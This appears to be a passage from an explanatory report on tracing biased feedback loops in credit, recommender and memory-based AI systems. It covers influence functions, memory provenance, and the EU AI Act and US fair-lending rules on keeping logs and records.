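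Replays of large models also vary by chance. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, none of ten reruns from the same first version reproduced the growth of one trait. A developer should therefore run a replay many times with and without the suspect data, or save the random numbers and the order of the data from the original training.

Training-data attribution tries to avoid this expense by estimating how a model would change if its developers removed a particular example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, popularised a method based on calculus. If θ is the model's parameters and *z* is one of *n* training examples, removing *z* changes the parameters by approximately

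(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*; θ)

Here ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss on that example, and *H* is the curvature of the average loss over all examples. An example has a large influence if the model fits it badly and the other data constrain the parameters only weakly.

The original lender's estimate of 12 per cent, from six defaults in fifty loans, is a simple case. With a squared loss (half the squared error), the slope for a defaulted loan is 0.12 − 1 and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing one default lowers the estimate by 0.88/50, or 1.76 percentage points. The exact drop is 1.80 points, since 5/49 is 10.2 per cent. The lender had two more defaults than it should have expected, but all six get the same score, so the method can't identify any two as the surplus.

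The approximation works less well for large neural networks, whose loss has a more complicated shape. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report that earlier methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the true effect of removing data. Their method differentiates through the training process and predicts that effect nearly as well as possible.

Even perfect attribution would explain how the data shaped the model but not how the data arose. The compounding lender that retrained on the latest year's loans had a skew of 9.8 points in round 5. The first year's loans had started the process, but they weren't in that round's training data, so their measured influence would be zero. An investigator would have to trace the current model to last year's loans, those loans to last year's interest rates, and those rates to the previous model, then repeat these steps for each earlier year.

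### Separating taste from the influence of recommendations

In a recommender system, the same viewing record can have two histories. Someone may have watched twenty horror films because they love horror, or because the site kept recommending it. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016) try to separate these explanations using a single snapshot of users' ratings, without knowing when users gave them.

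They assume that the site recommends items similar to those a user has already rated, and that users' acceptance of these recommendations adds to the ratings. They then break the table of ratings into independent patterns, such as a shared liking for horror, each with a certain strength. In a simplified form, a pattern with a true strength of *s* appears in the observed ratings with strength

*s*/(1 − α*s*²)

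where α is the strength of the feedback. If α is 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.5 appears as 0.67, and one with a true strength of 0.8 appears as 2.22. The stronger taste was 1.6 times the weaker one but now looks 3.3 times as strong. An investigator who knows α can reverse the formula and recover the original strengths.

If the investigator wrongly assumes that α is 0.5, the same observed strength of 2.22 gives a true strength of 1.03 instead of 0.8. The method's distinction between taste and influence therefore depends on an assumption about the recommender that the snapshot can't confirm. A site could check α by withholding some recommendations at random and seeing what people choose without them.

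### Sources for stored memories

In a language model with persistent memory, a bias may originate in a sentence from a conversation months earlier. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on such systems. Two of the properties it examines, provenance and recoverability, are especially useful for tracing. Provenance is a record of the source, time and processing steps that produced a stored item. Recoverability is the ability to undo the item's effects, including other items derived from it and decisions that relied on it.

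Without provenance records, summarising can make a bias impossible to trace. Suppose an assistant combines twenty remarks into one summary, and later combines twenty summaries into a general rule about what the user wants, so that the rule may rest on 400 remarks. If the software deletes those remarks and keeps no links to them, nobody can tell whether the rule came from one prejudiced remark or from hundreds of sensible ones. Ding and colleagues note that summarising can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, while the summary still does well on tests of general recall.

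Deleting the remark may not help either, since copies of its content can survive in summaries. Ding and colleagues found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or deleting it. They describe rollback, which restores an earlier state, as the rarest capability. They also designed a pilot test that scores whether a system can change and repair its stored records properly, not only its answers.

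Automatic forgetting is a less reliable safeguard than it sounds. Lam and colleagues describe a rule that lowers a memory's relevance as time passes:

*w* = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ)

Here *t* is the time since the software last retrieved the memory, η (eta) sets how quickly relevance declines, and κ (kappa) sets the shape of the decline. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, a memory that the software hasn't retrieved for 90 days has a relevance of 0.05, and the software might discard it. But the relevance of a prejudice that the software retrieves every week never falls below 0.79, so the prejudice could stay active after the software has discarded the unused memory it came from.

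Provenance shows which memories the software retrieved, but not which of them affected an answer. To find out, a developer can repeat the request many times with and without a particular memory, using the same version of the model. This requires a copy of the memory store saved from when the answer was given, because the current one may contain later additions and summaries.

### European rules on feedback loops and logs

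The EU's AI Act addresses both feedback loops and records. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk of biased feedback loops and to address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The article concerns systems that keep learning, so it may not cover a loop that runs through a fixed rule, such as the one in the shop that ranks products by past sales.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For a credit model, it doesn't expressly require the probability of each approval, a copy of every model version or a random holdout.

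Under Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, developers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, so they may keep them longer. Article 18 requires developers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. This documentation describes relevant changes to the system, which could help an investigator date an error, but the investigator can't rerun a description as they could a saved model.

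Six months is a very short time for a lender to keep its logs. The lender could delete the record of a decision before the borrower defaults, and then have no way to connect the default to the prediction that set the interest rate.

National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for credit models from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI that forms part of a regulated product.

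### American rules on claims and evidence

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. The text published by FindLaw gives people five years from a violation to sue. If a federal agency or the Attorney General starts a case within that time, victims can also sue up to a year after that case starts.

The time limit runs from the violation, not from the model's first error. Someone whom the lender wrongly refuses in year 10 can therefore sue until year 15. But Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the information used to assess them for only 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The lender in the two histories could discard its first year's records early in year 4. The applicant could then still sue in time, but without the early loan records that might explain the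 refusal.

A change to federal rules in 2026 made explanations more important. Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", which made lenders liable for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the bureau now maintains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

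Under an effects test, B's members could challenge the high interest rates by showing that the pricing policy harmed them without a good business reason. They wouldn't need to prove how it began. If only deliberate discrimination counts, they have to show that someone treated them differently because of a protected characteristic, or used a stand-in for one. In the bad-luck history, B's members might have no federal credit claim even with a complete record, because nobody meant to harm them. In other cases, the decisive evidence could be an old document about why staff chose an input, and such documents are easily lost.

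The legal position isn't settled. Two civil rights and community groups sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) by NCLC, one of the organisations representing them. Theirs is the second such case, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. When the CFPB issued the rule in April, an analysis on Mondaq advised lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they could still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending, according to NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation. A borrower's chance of success may therefore depend on the type of loan and the state.

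### What bank examiners look for

Banks also answer to supervisors, who can ask for records without waiting for a lawsuit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its general guidance on models with two other federal agencies in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers the validation and monitoring of models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it.

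In November, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for examiners, which applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The framework uses "super intelligence" for what the OCC previously called artificial intelligence, so the name doesn't imply that the systems outperform people. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks may track where their data came from and how long they keep it. This includes new data from a system's outputs, logs and user feedback, which an investigator would need to trace a feedback loop. The framework also suggests documenting a system's purpose and permitted data before deployment and after each material change.

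These are suggestions, since the framework creates no new requirements. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely. But Better Markets, an organization that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the framework leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the organization wants lenders to explain every adverse credit decision made with AI and to submit their models to independent audits. An explanation of one refusal would help an applicant find an error in their file, but it wouldn't reveal that the lender's past decisions had distorted the data on the applicant's whole group.

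### Retention periods and real delays

The next table compares these periods with how long earlier cases took to become public. The rules didn't apply to most of those cases, so the comparison shows only whether records kept for these periods would still have existed when someone outside the organisation knew where to look.

| Rule | Period | Cases that became public within a period of this length |
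|---|---|---|
| Minimum for logs under the AI Act | 6 months | GPT-4o update |
| Credit applications under Regulation B | 25 months | GPT-4o update, and possibly the visa tool |
| Documents under the Earnest settlement | 4 years | The above and Facebook's ranking change |
| Claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 5 years | The above and possibly State Farm's software |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | 10 years | All of the above and the Dutch benefits model |

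The visa tool is only a possible case because its delay depends on whether one measures it to the inspector's report or to the legal challenge. State Farm's software is also only a possible case because its starting date is uncertain.

Keeping everything for ten years would create risks, since loan files contain sensitive information that thieves could steal or staff could misuse. A lender can reduce these risks by keeping full files for a shorter time and a smaller set of records for longer. For the bad-luck history, the most useful records would be each model version, the rules and interest rates in force, the probability of each decision, and outcomes for a protected random sample. The sample is needed because old models can reproduce the lender's predictions but can't show what would have happened to the people it refused.
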